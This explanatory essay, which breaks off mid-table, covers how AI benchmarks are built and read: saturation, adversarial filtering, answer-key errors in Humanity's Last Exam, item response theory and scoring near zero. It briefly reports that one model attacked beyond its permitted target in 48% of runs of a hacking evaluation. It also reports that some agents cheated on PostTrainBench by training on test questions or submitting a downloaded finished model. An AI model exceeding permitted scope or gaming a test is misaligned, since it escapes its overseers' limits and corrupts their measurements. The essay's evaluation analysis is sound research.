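OpenAI's results two months later include a saturated safety test, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, up from 78.5% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. The reason it gave was concern that models had already been trained on the older flaws, rather than the perfect score.

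| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench, first attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SRE-Bench, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

The new version leaves room for improvement again, and the two models score far apart on it, with GPT-6 Astra at 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the older version, which suggests that the older test poorly predicted how the model would handle fresh flaws, whether because it knew the old ones or because the new ones are harder. But a score of 39.0% does not show that GPT-6 Astra can't carry out attacks, since an attacker needs only one that works and the model produced many. It also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. SRE-Bench, which requires a model to work out what a program does without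 seeing its source code, was also new, and GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score right away.

OpenAI also relied on expert-led assessments, in which the model used previously unknown flaws to run its own code in browsers with strengthened defences. The company concluded that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and released it with restrictions on advanced attack work. By then the model's ability was no longer in doubt, and the remaining safety question was how well the restrictions would hold.

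Safety teams sometimes want tasks that a model cannot complete, so they can see how it behaves when it is stuck. OpenAI built an evaluation of difficult or impossible hacking tasks to find out whether a model would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Such a test is designed to have a low pass rate, and easier tasks would make it less useful.

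### From tasks people can do to tasks nobody has done

In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), John Yang, the lead author of the ProgramBench paper, describes Press's five levels of benchmarking. People can do the tasks on levels one to three, which Yang does not distinguish from one another. Level four covers work that people have done but that a model must finish in far less time. Level five covers problems that nobody has solved.

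| Level | Example | How to check an answer | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Repairing a reported bug, as in SWE-bench | Compare it with work that people have already done | Experts can attempt the tasks in hours |
| 4 | Rebuilding an existing program, as in ProgramBench | Compare its behaviour with the original program's | Possible in principle, but very expensive |
| 5 | Solving an open problem in mathematics | Run a checking program or ask experts | None, since nobody has succeeded |

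Yang puts ProgramBench on level four. He says he could not write FFmpeg, a widely used program for converting audio and video, from scratch in a month, but that a model might. When he and his colleagues released SWE-bench, people told him it seemed impossible, and he heard the same about ProgramBench. He finds this scepticism helpful.

A human baseline becomes very expensive on level four. The median program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines of code, and the largest has about 2.7 million. If an engineer needed only one week per program, a single attempt at all 200 programs would take about four years of work, and a proper baseline would need several engineers. Benchmark makers instead guess how long people would take. Adamczewski estimates that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild one MirrorCode program, whose original has about 16,000 lines. He calls this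 estimate "extremely speculative" and says he has no data on human times. But people wrote the original program, so we know people can do the task given enough time.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that if models keep improving, people may become unable to invent tasks that tell the best models apart, to supply correct answers, or to judge complicated solutions. The paper calls this the "post-comprehension regime" and proposes a benchmarking method that relies on critiques of the models' answers.

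Benchmark builders can choose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring a very large number, for example, can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors. Epoch AI uses the same principle in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Each contributor also writes a program that checks proposed solutions. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team and reviews all the problems, argues that nobody needs to extrapolate from a success on this benchmark, because some mathematician wanted that very problem solved.

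Failures on such a benchmark are hard to interpret, unlike successes. A model may fail because the problem is too hard for it, or because the problem has no solution of the kind that the checking program accepts. A score of zero is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks any particular ability. A percentage score also means less than usual because the problems differ so much from one another. Epoch AI suggests treating each problem as a case study.

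Unsolved problems are now a practical source of benchmark tasks. In June 2026 Yang still called level five "more sci-fi", but by September GPT-6 Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

### Cost and short life

The main objection to building hard benchmarks is that they cost too much and don't last. The host of a 2026 Epoch AI podcast raised this with Burnham and Adamczewski, saying that developers may spend millions of dollars and six months on a benchmark that models saturate within months of its release, or even before.

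Running a hard benchmark is expensive too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $27.09 per task on ProgramBench, or about $5,400 for all 200 tasks. GPT 5 mini cost about $6 in total, but it stopped much sooner. Oliver Chen worries that rising costs will discourage AI developers from running such tests.

Adamczewski accepts that benchmarks will cost more as their tasks get harder, but he expects their benefits to grow too, because knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful. He argues that if every other benchmark were saturated, the team with the one unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests comparing the cost of benchmarks with the revenue of AI companies, since even millions of dollars are small by comparison. This is a fair answer for society as a whole, but it doesn't help a university group that has to find the money.

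Burnham thinks a benchmark has some value even if models saturate it early. If they score 100% on the day it is released, people at least learn how far AI has come, which they could previously only guess. He also points to GPQA, whose makers paid several experts to review every question. The makers finished it in late 2023, before today's reasoning models existed, and by his account it lasted about two years.

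How much it matters that models soon master a benchmark depends on what the benchmark is for. A safety team may need it only for a single decision about one model, and a research team that wanted a target has succeeded when its model reaches the top score. It matters most to people who want to track progress on one scale over many years, who also have the greatest need for room for scores to rise.

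Adamczewski worries instead that an expensive, hard benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. He thinks OpenAI probably spent millions of dollars on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks meant to give early warning of automation, but he doesn't see the models' high scores reflected in productivity statistics. Burnham answers that GDPval's tasks are self-contained, unlike most jobs, so people should have expected AI to take over such tasks and not whole occupations. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* likewise recommends that benchmark makers start from a larger question than whether AI can do one specific task.

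Burnham and Adamczewski both think that benchmark makers could work faster. Burnham recommends releasing a few difficult tasks early and continuing only if models fail them. His rule of thumb is that a task can be made into a benchmark if someone who wants an AI system to do it spends half a day trying to make it succeed and fails. Adamczewski guesses that AI tools already double his own speed, and he would have liked more engineers on MirrorCode. These remedies help less with FrontierMath: Open Problems, where the slowest part is thinking of a problem that is unsolved, interesting and easy to check. Burnham asked AI systems to suggest some, but their ideas did not impress him.

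## The case against aiming for a low score at launch

Benchmark makers often advertise how badly the leading models do. When the newsletter SemiAnalysis launched a benchmark of professional and research work in November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) called it "a true frontier-level benchmark" and added that the best model scored just 12%.

Shashwat Goel, an AI researcher who blogs as shash42, thinks a low launch score is the wrong goal. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (2026), he argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise its score, whatever its name suggests. Hardly anyone has tried to raise the score on launch day, but if the benchmark becomes popular, developers will try hard, using better prompts, specially made training data and AI agents that run experiments on their own. Goel wants benchmark makers to try some of these methods themselves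 before launch and judge their benchmark by how low the score stays.

He quotes Press's guide as an example of the advice he disagrees with, but he does not object to hard benchmarks. He points out that the guide also includes a warning about easy ways to raise a score, in a section of bonus guidelines that he thinks people overlook.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut lets a model score higher without having the ability that the benchmark's makers want to measure. Memorised answers are the best-known example, but Goel is more worried about shortcuts that come from a benchmark's design.

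The answer options in multiple-choice questions often contain clues to the correct one. The person writing a question has to invent the wrong options, and these may resemble each other in some way. A model can then pick the odd one out without reading the question. To measure this, Goel and his colleagues used a language model to turn the answer options of popular benchmarks into lists of numbers, then trained a very simple program to choose the correct option from those numbers. The program never received the questions, so any score above chance came from clues in the options. That score is a lower bound on how well a model could do from the options alone, because a more powerful method might find more clues.

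Questions about images can have a similar weakness. Goel reports that at least half of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with images, can be answered without looking at the images. A developer whose model scores 50% therefore can't be sure that the model used any of them. Yet the testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, describes MMMU-Pro as an improved version of an older benchmark and says that the new version "eliminates shortcuts and guessing strategies".

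*PostTrainBench* (2026), a less obvious case, tests how well AI agents can do post-training, the stage of development that turns a base model, which can only continue a text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and has to raise the model's score on that benchmark. At launch in March 2026, the best agent reached 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the small models' own developers had post-trained. *PostTrainBench* is meant to help people track how far AI can automate AI research.

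Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished assistant and submitting it. Goel is interested in distillation, a strategy that involves no cheating, in which the agent trains the small model on reasoning that a stronger model has already written. Ten hours on one chip is very little time for a small model to learn by trial and error. Distillation is much quicker, and people have posted plenty of suitable text online. The two best agents when Goel wrote, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, used it in most of their runs. An agent's score therefore depends heavily on whether it finds text from the most recent strong model.

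A high score on PostTrainBench is weak evidence that AI can improve itself, because a company that already has the strongest model has no better model to distill. The score is still evidence of a useful ability, since an agent has to choose the data, run the training and check the result without help, and distillation is a common way to improve a small model.

Other researchers have since worked on raising the scores, as Goel would expect. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), published eight months after the benchmark, lists several systems that improved the results. Among these, DataMaster organises the agent's search for training data and shares what it finds between attempts, ANDES generates new data, and AutoTrainess guides the agent through planning, training and evaluation.

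People often tell Goel that a shortcut doesn't matter if current models don't use it. He agrees that it doesn't matter for scores at launch, but says later models may use it, and people will then draw wrong conclusions about which model or training method is better. Others say they want to measure models as they come, without special prompts. Goel answers that a developer can train a model to behave as if it always had the special prompt, and the model will then get the higher score without it.

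To fix this, he suggests that benchmark makers look for shortcuts with the same tools developers will use. They can train a small model on similar tasks, improve the harness, or give the data and code to a coding agent and ask it how to exploit them. He also suggests imagining a model trained on many similar tasks until it scores 90%, and asking what it still couldn't do. If it would still lack most of the ability the benchmark is named for, the makers should change the tasks or the name.

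Benchmark makers who use Goel's rule also need to check that the tasks are sound. Wrong answers in the answer key also keep the score low, and a model can't overcome them by getting better at the subject. A benchmark maker who looked only at how low the score stayed under pressure would have no reason to correct them.

### How adversarial filtering works

The most direct way to get a low score at launch is adversarial filtering, which has four steps:

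1. Collect candidate tasks and their answers.
2. Run one or more current models on all of them.
3. Remove the tasks that the models get right.
4. Publish the rest as the benchmark.

The models from step 2 will score close to zero on the result, however well they did on the full collection.

Goel gives an example in which a model solves 70% of the candidate tasks and the benchmark's makers keep only the 30% it got wrong. With 1,000 candidates, that leaves 300 tasks. The model scores 0% on these, and people conclude that AI can't do this kind of work. Then an equally capable model comes out whose mistakes are independent of the first model's. The makers chose the 300 tasks because the first model failed them, so they are no harder than average for the second, which solves about 210 of them, or 70%. The score has risen from 0% to 70% although AI has not improved.

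Real models tend to fail on the same tasks, as Goel acknowledges. If the second model failed the same 300 tasks, it would also score 0%. For a more realistic case in between, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 tasks are beyond both models, and that each model also fails 100 of the other 800 by chance. The filtered benchmark then consists of 200 tasks that the second model can't do and 100 that it has an 87.5% chance each of solving. The second model scores about 29%, again with no gain in ability.

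Some of the progress on a filtered benchmark can therefore come from how its makers chose the tasks. Goel worries that if many benchmarks are like this, people will learn to ignore large improvements because they have seen so many that changed nothing in their own experience.

Worse, filtering also concentrates errors in the answer key. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and that a model solves 90% of the other 970. The filter removes the 873 sound questions the model solved and keeps the 97 it failed. It also keeps all 30 faulty questions, because a wrong key marks a correct answer as a failure. (The model could pass one by making the same mistake as the key, but this should be rare.) The filtered test has 127 questions, and about 24% of them are faulty, up from 3%.

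The problem grows as the models used for filtering get better:

| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share of the filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 99% | about 10 | 30 | about 75% |

Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the failures behind a near-zero score on an ordinary collection of questions. But they could if a strong enough filter had removed the questions that models answer correctly, even if only 3% of the original answer keys were wrong.

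### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known benchmark built this way. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI asked experts for questions at the limits of their fields and paid between $500 and $5,000 for high-quality contributions. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports.

A question could enter the exam only if several frontier models got it wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors made about 70,000 attempts, of which some 13,000 passed this filter and went to human reviewers. The reviewers and organisers reduced these to 3,000. According to Scale AI, the organisers later cut the set to 2,500 by acting on public feedback and removing questions whose answers were easy to find by searching.

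At launch, GPT-4o scored 3.3% on Humanity's Last Exam and o1, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored 9.1%, according to The Decoder. On the final set they scored 2.7% and 8%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), which says "the low scores were the point". Phan and colleagues also say the low scores are partly by design. The models used for filtering score above zero because a model can fail a question once and get it right on another attempt.

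The questions that survived the filter were much harder for models of that generation, and chance played only a small part in the low score. The launch result for Grok 2, which was not used for filtering, supports this. If models' mistakes were independent, Grok 2 should have done about as well on the exam as on the unfiltered questions, about four-fifths of which the filter models had together solved. It scored 3.0%, almost the same as GPT-4o.

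For the same reason, Goel's arithmetic can't explain most of the later rise in scores. The exam's makers predicted that models would pass 50% by late 2025. The best score the University of Sydney listed in January 2026 was 38.3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis now ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 61.4%. The University of Sydney's article argues that such gains only show that models have become better at the kinds of questions in the exam, because developers treat the benchmark as a target. The scores alone can't show how far the improvement extends beyond exam questions.

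The best score is also hard to determine. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that many rankings leave out models that use tools, such as web search, and that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions. These inconsistencies alone may explain a three-point difference between two leaderboards.

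### How many of the exam's answers are wrong?

If a contributor to the exam had the wrong answer to their own question, they would have seen every model fail and could easily have concluded that the question was hard. Human reviewers should have caught such errors, but they did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. It used independent experts and an agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. Whether the other 20% were correct depended on how one interpreted the question. Ríos traces the errors to the rule that a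 question had to defeat frontier models. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, responded with their own reviews. In a revised version of their paper, they estimate that experts would dispute 15.4% of the answers in the whole exam, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They add that the figure would be 25% with only one reviewer per question. Part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many reviewers must agree that an answer is wrong. Even the lower figure is high for an exam that people use to compare models whose scores differ by only a few points.

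Filtering could have left many wrong answers in the finished exam even if the contributors were not careless. If 15.4% of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter had a wrong answer, that would be about 2,000 questions, or just under 3% of the 70,000 attempts. Experts writing very difficult questions could easily make mistakes at that rate. The calculation is rough, because some attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones and the later reviews must have removed some errors.

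*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the most detailed correction. The team had experts check the question, answer and explanation for all 2,500 items, and compared the answers with repeated attempts by several models. They accepted 668 items unchanged. Two independent groups of experts proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which led to 1,143 corrected items. The team could not settle the remaining 689, and published them separately with a note on the kind of expert each one needs.

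More than 27% of the exam may have been usable, because an unsettled item can still be correct, and more than half of the categories in the team's list of faults concern the explanation, which isn't scored. The effect on scores is more informative. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average overall, and 30 to 40 points on the items where the original question or answer was wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those items, they would make up about 18% to 33% of the exam, close to the range found by the other audits.

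Alibaba develops its own models, and the team used models' answers as evidence about which answer keys were wrong. The corrections could therefore favour the answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with whether an item had a faulty question or answer. Models were criticised early on because, at launch, they were usually very sure of answers that the exam marked as wrong, but some of those answers may have been right.

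If all the answers covered by the makers' 15.4% estimate are wrong, the highest achievable score on the original exam is about 85%. The best score of 61.4% would then be about 23 points below the maximum, rather than the 39 points measured from 100%.

The exam now has several corrected versions. Its makers started HLE-Rolling, which they can update as people report errors. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes the newer HLE-Diamond as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond in its main index of model ability, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original exam as a legacy test.

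### An objection from 2021

Researchers were arguing about adversarial filtering long before Humanity's Last Exam. Around 2020, as models saturated GLUE and similar tests, some began paying people to write questions that a particular model would get wrong. The DynaBench project promoted this approach.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the existing tests were not working, but argued that collecting tasks that models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Keeping only those tasks removes the skills a model already has from the test, even if they are essential to the ability being tested. A reading test built this way might contain no ordinary reading, and a new model that had become worse at ordinary reading would not score any lower.

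They also saw a bad incentive. A model can do well on a filtered test by making fewer mistakes than the model used for filtering, or just by making different ones, because filtering has removed the tasks that the filtering model got right and the new model would get wrong. Goel's second model, which scores 70% without being better than the first, is an extreme case. Bowman and Dahl imagined researchers deliberately avoiding the filtering model's training data so that their own model would fail on different tasks.

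Their paper also gives an example of how briefly a low score can last. When researchers assembled the SuperGLUE collection in 2019, they left out most of the tasks others had proposed, because the language model BERT already matched a majority vote of crowd workers on them. They kept eight tasks on which BERT did poorly. By 2021, models had effectively saturated all eight.

### Why benchmark makers still filter

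People who build filtered benchmarks can reply that nobody knows a cheaper way to find out what models can't do. Models' failures are hard to predict, and running models on a question costs far less than asking an expert whether they will fail it. For Humanity's Last Exam, the filter rejected about 57,000 attempts before a reviewer saw them. Reviewing those at five minutes each would have taken 4,750 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

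Bowman and Dahl accept that a harder test can also be much smaller, provided that its answers are reliable. They estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. In his slides for a talk on the paper, Bowman suggests that a test still useful above 98% could need more than 100,000 questions and cost over a million dollars. He also calls searching for questions that a model gets wrong a promising way to spot problems in its behaviour, even though it does nothing to make a benchmark valid.

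A benchmark can also leave room for improvement without selecting difficult questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a prompt, their average fell to 85.8%. This tests reliability on simple tasks, which selecting only difficult questions would miss. But the best model still scored 92.4% under the stricter rule, which leaves much less room for improvement than Humanity's Last Exam did at launch.

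Filtering concentrates the wrong keys, which can even be an advantage if the makers check the questions afterwards. In the example with 1,000 questions, an expert who carefully reads the 127 that remain will see all 30 faulty ones, and without filtering would have to read the whole collection to find them. Humanity's Last Exam could have done the same with its final 3,000 questions before the launch, with a small fraction of the work needed to check all 70,000 attempts.

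## How much a near-zero score tells, in numbers

People who build benchmarks that models fail usually assume a hard test gives them more information than an easy one. Exam designers have a method for checking such assumptions.

### Item response theory

The method, item response theory, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from a record of who got what right. In a common version, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

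P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. As ability rises, the chance follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%.

Statisticians calculate the information that one attempt at a task gives about a model's ability as a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of success and a is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. This is highest at P = 0.5, when the result is hardest to predict. We learn almost nothing from a failure we already expected. At P = 0.02 or P = 0.98, a task gives about a thirteenth as much information as at P = 0.5.

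| Chance of success | Information per task, compared with the peak | Tasks needed to match 200 tasks at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 200 |
| 20% or 80% | 64% | 313 |
| 10% or 90% | 36% | 556 |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 1,053 |
| 2% or 98% | 8% | 2,551 |
| 0.5% or 99.5% | 2% | 10,050 |

A benchmark on which every model scores near zero is as poor for ranking today's models as a saturated one. Hard benchmarks are therefore not the most informative if "hard" means that every model fails.

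As models improve, hard benchmarks become more informative and saturated ones become less so. Suppose ability rises enough to add 2 to a(θ − b). On the hard benchmark, the success rate rises from 2% to 13%, and each task becomes almost six times as informative. On the saturated one, it rises from 98% to 99.7%, and each task becomes about a seventh as informative. The builders of hard benchmarks are therefore right that these will be useful for testing later models, as long as the tasks can be done at all.

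Benchmark makers also have to decide how widely to spread the difficulty of their questions. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally difficult, the benchmark measures very precisely, but only for models near that level. Varying the difficulty a lot covers a wide range of models but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

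### What the theory finds in real benchmarks

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to the results of 12 models on 41,871 tasks from 11 established benchmarks. Its version of the formula adds a guessing rate and a feasibility for each task. The guessing rate is the chance that a model without the ability succeeds, and the feasibility is the highest chance of success that even a very able model has.

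Most of these benchmarks were too easy for the best models. Few tasks had a difficulty above 1.0, while the top models had abilities well above 3. If we ignore guessing and feasibility, a model with an ability of 3 passes a task of difficulty 1 about 88% of the time when a is 1, and 98% when a is 2.

GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, a set of science questions that require theorems, carried the most information per task and were among the three hardest benchmarks. This supports the case for harder tests. But the two benchmarks also had the lowest feasibility, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of vague or badly designed questions.

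The team then picked the 1,000 most informative tasks and compared the models' order on them with a ranking based on human votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Among the stronger models, τ was 0.24 for the full collection and 0.90 for the 1,000 tasks. These values correspond to only seven models, with 13 of the 21 possible pairs matching the human order on the full collection and 20 on the 1,000 tasks. The team picked the tasks using results from the same models, so the improvement might be smaller for new models.

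Picking the tasks with the highest discrimination worked badly because the strong models all got the same score on them. Those tasks sharply separated weak models from strong ones, but a task with a steep curve only helps to compare models whose ability is near the steep part.

A benchmark can be hard on average and still be poor at separating the best models. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed the answers of 29 models to 513 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They removed the 85 questions that every model failed, because the results show only that these were too hard for all 29 models, not how hard they are. The models averaged 17% on the other 428, yet the test measured middling models most precisely and the strongest much less precisely.

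This finding is tentative. With so few models, the estimates, including the ability level at which the test was most precise, changed depending on where the calculation started. The formula also did not account for guessing, although every question was multiple-choice. The 85 questions the team removed may be the most useful for comparing later models.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), a follow-up to the method of Zhou and colleagues, reports that the estimated information fell to almost nothing for many tasks, especially for the weakest and strongest models. Much of this drop disappeared when the calculation allowed for uncertainty about each task's difficulty. A task that looks hopeless may be a little easier than estimated, in which case it still provides some information.

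### What zero out of 200 establishes

A score of zero on 200 independent tasks still puts an upper limit on the model's likely success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of failing all 200 is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when p is 1.5%. A zero therefore gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.5%.

When a model solves none of a benchmark's tasks, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives roughly the upper limit on its success rate. Small benchmarks set much weaker limits. Zero out of 15 is compatible with a success rate of up to 18%, while zero out of 2,500 limits it to about 0.12%.

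The usual formula for the error bar doesn't work for scores near zero. It uses the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score and n is the number of tasks, so a score of zero gets an error bar of zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods, such as the Wilson interval, for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. For 0 out of 200, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9%. Its upper end is a little higher than the one-sided 95% limit of 1.5%, mainly because the Wilson interval splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends.

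The limit holds only for this harness, budget, scoring rule and kind of task. It also depends on the tasks failing independently. If a single fault in the harness made all 200 runs fail, the result is closer to one observation than to 200.

A score of zero also doesn't show how far a model is from succeeding. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath even though GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

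Small differences between near-zero scores are also weak evidence that one model is better. Suppose one model solves 2 of 200 tasks (1%) and another solves 4 (2%). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is about 1.2 percentage points, so the 1-point gap is within the noise. If the models instead scored 50% and 60% on 200 tasks, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the 10-point gap would be about two standard errors.

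In item response theory, going from 1% to 2% takes a larger gain in ability than going from 50% to 60%, even though the score rises by 1 point instead of 10. If a is 1, the gains are about 0.70 and 0.41. The benchmark therefore misses a larger improvement near zero than the one it just about detects around 50%. It would need nearly 1,200 tasks for the gap between 1% and 2% to reach two standard errors.

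When two models attempt the same tasks, researchers can often detect smaller differences by comparing the results task by task. That doesn't help much here, because even if the higher-scoring model passed both tasks that the other passed, the only evidence that it is better would be the two extra tasks it passed.

### How 770 checks turn small errors into zeros

All-or-nothing scoring can keep a capable model's score near zero. ProgramBench has a median of 770 checks per task, according to Yang and colleagues. If a model passes each check with probability p, and the checks are independent, it completes a 770-check task with probability p⁷⁷⁰.

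| Chance of passing each check | Average number of failed checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.7 | 0.04% |
| 99.5% | 3.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.8 | 46% |
| 99.99% | 0.08 | 93% |

Cutting the model's error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises its score from almost nothing to 2%, and cutting it further to 0.1% raises the score to 46%. The score therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly, even when the model improves steadily. A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objected that anyone can make a benchmark's curve sharper by grouping questions and failing a model for any mistake in the group.

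Real checks are not independent, because one missing feature can make many of them fail together. If the 770 checks passed or failed in groups of ten, there would be only 77 separate chances to fail. A model that passed each group 99.5% of the time would then complete 68% of the tasks, not 2%. The figures in the table are therefore only illustrative, but the score will behave similarly on any task with many separate chances to fail.

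The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. The model completes t steps with probability pᵗ, so it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%.

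The team then tested how far real models depart from this formula. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked it to keep a running total as they named words one by one. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model answering without reasoning steps, was almost perfect on the first word, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

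Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. The models made more mistakes after the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, which suggests that errors lead to further errors. Reasoning models did not have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Sinha and colleagues conclude that people should not mistake errors in carrying out a long task for an inability to reason, and they apply this to the puzzle failures in *The Illusion of Thinking*.

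### The debate about emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden jumps in scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to abilities that small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. People working on AI safety worried that a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule caused most of these jumps. They asked models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got bigger. Scores improved smoothly when the researchers instead measured how many corrections each of the same answers needed.

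They also generated many more test questions, and with enough of them, even the smallest models scored above chance under the strict rule. The earlier zeros had come from tests too small to detect rare successes. They then found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit.

Not every jump disappears under a gentler rule. The 2022 paper had already tried partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used the probability that models gave to the correct answer on two sets of exam questions. This too began to improve only after the models' prediction error on their training text had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, objects that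 one of the charts by Schaeffer and colleagues can create an illusion of smoothness. (The chart has a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as one from 10% to 100%.)

Scoring rules explain many sudden jumps, but probably not all. Even a jump that comes from the scoring rule can matter to someone who needs a program that passes every check.

### What partial credit gains and loses

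Partial credit adds the most information when the strict score is near zero. Again assuming independent checks, a scoring program that reports only whether all 770 passed keeps about 0.3% of the information in the separate results when the pass rate per check is 99%, 8% when it is 99.5%, and about two-thirds when it is 99.9%. A developer whose model is stuck at zero therefore has good reason to look at the individual checks. Ignoring them loses much less information when a model completes half the tasks.

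Partial credit also loses information, because it usually gives every check the same weight. A program may pass hundreds of checks on its error messages and fail the few that test its main purpose. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests weighting the checks, such as 100 for an important one and 1 for a rarely used feature. But somebody has to choose the weights, and different weights could change the models' ranking.

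Developers have another way to get information from failed tasks. They often train several small models to make decisions about a large one, such as which collection of text to train it on. A benchmark helps with this only if the small models' ranking on it predicts how large models trained the same way would rank. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines when that prediction holds, using 30 benchmarks and 465 open models.

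One study defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores among comparable models, divided by their average score. Noise is how much one model's score fluctuates over the last stretch of its training, also relative to its average. The study used models trained on 25 different collections of text to check how often the ranking of two small models matched the ranking of two larger ones. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well, but the ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79.

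Small models fail nearly all the problems on some of these benchmarks, so the researchers also measured the probability that a model gives to the text of the correct answer, adjusted for length. This probability can rise long before the model gets a single problem right. The table shows how often results from models with 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) correctly predicted the order of models with 1 billion. Guessing would be right about half the time.

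| Benchmark | Usual score | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
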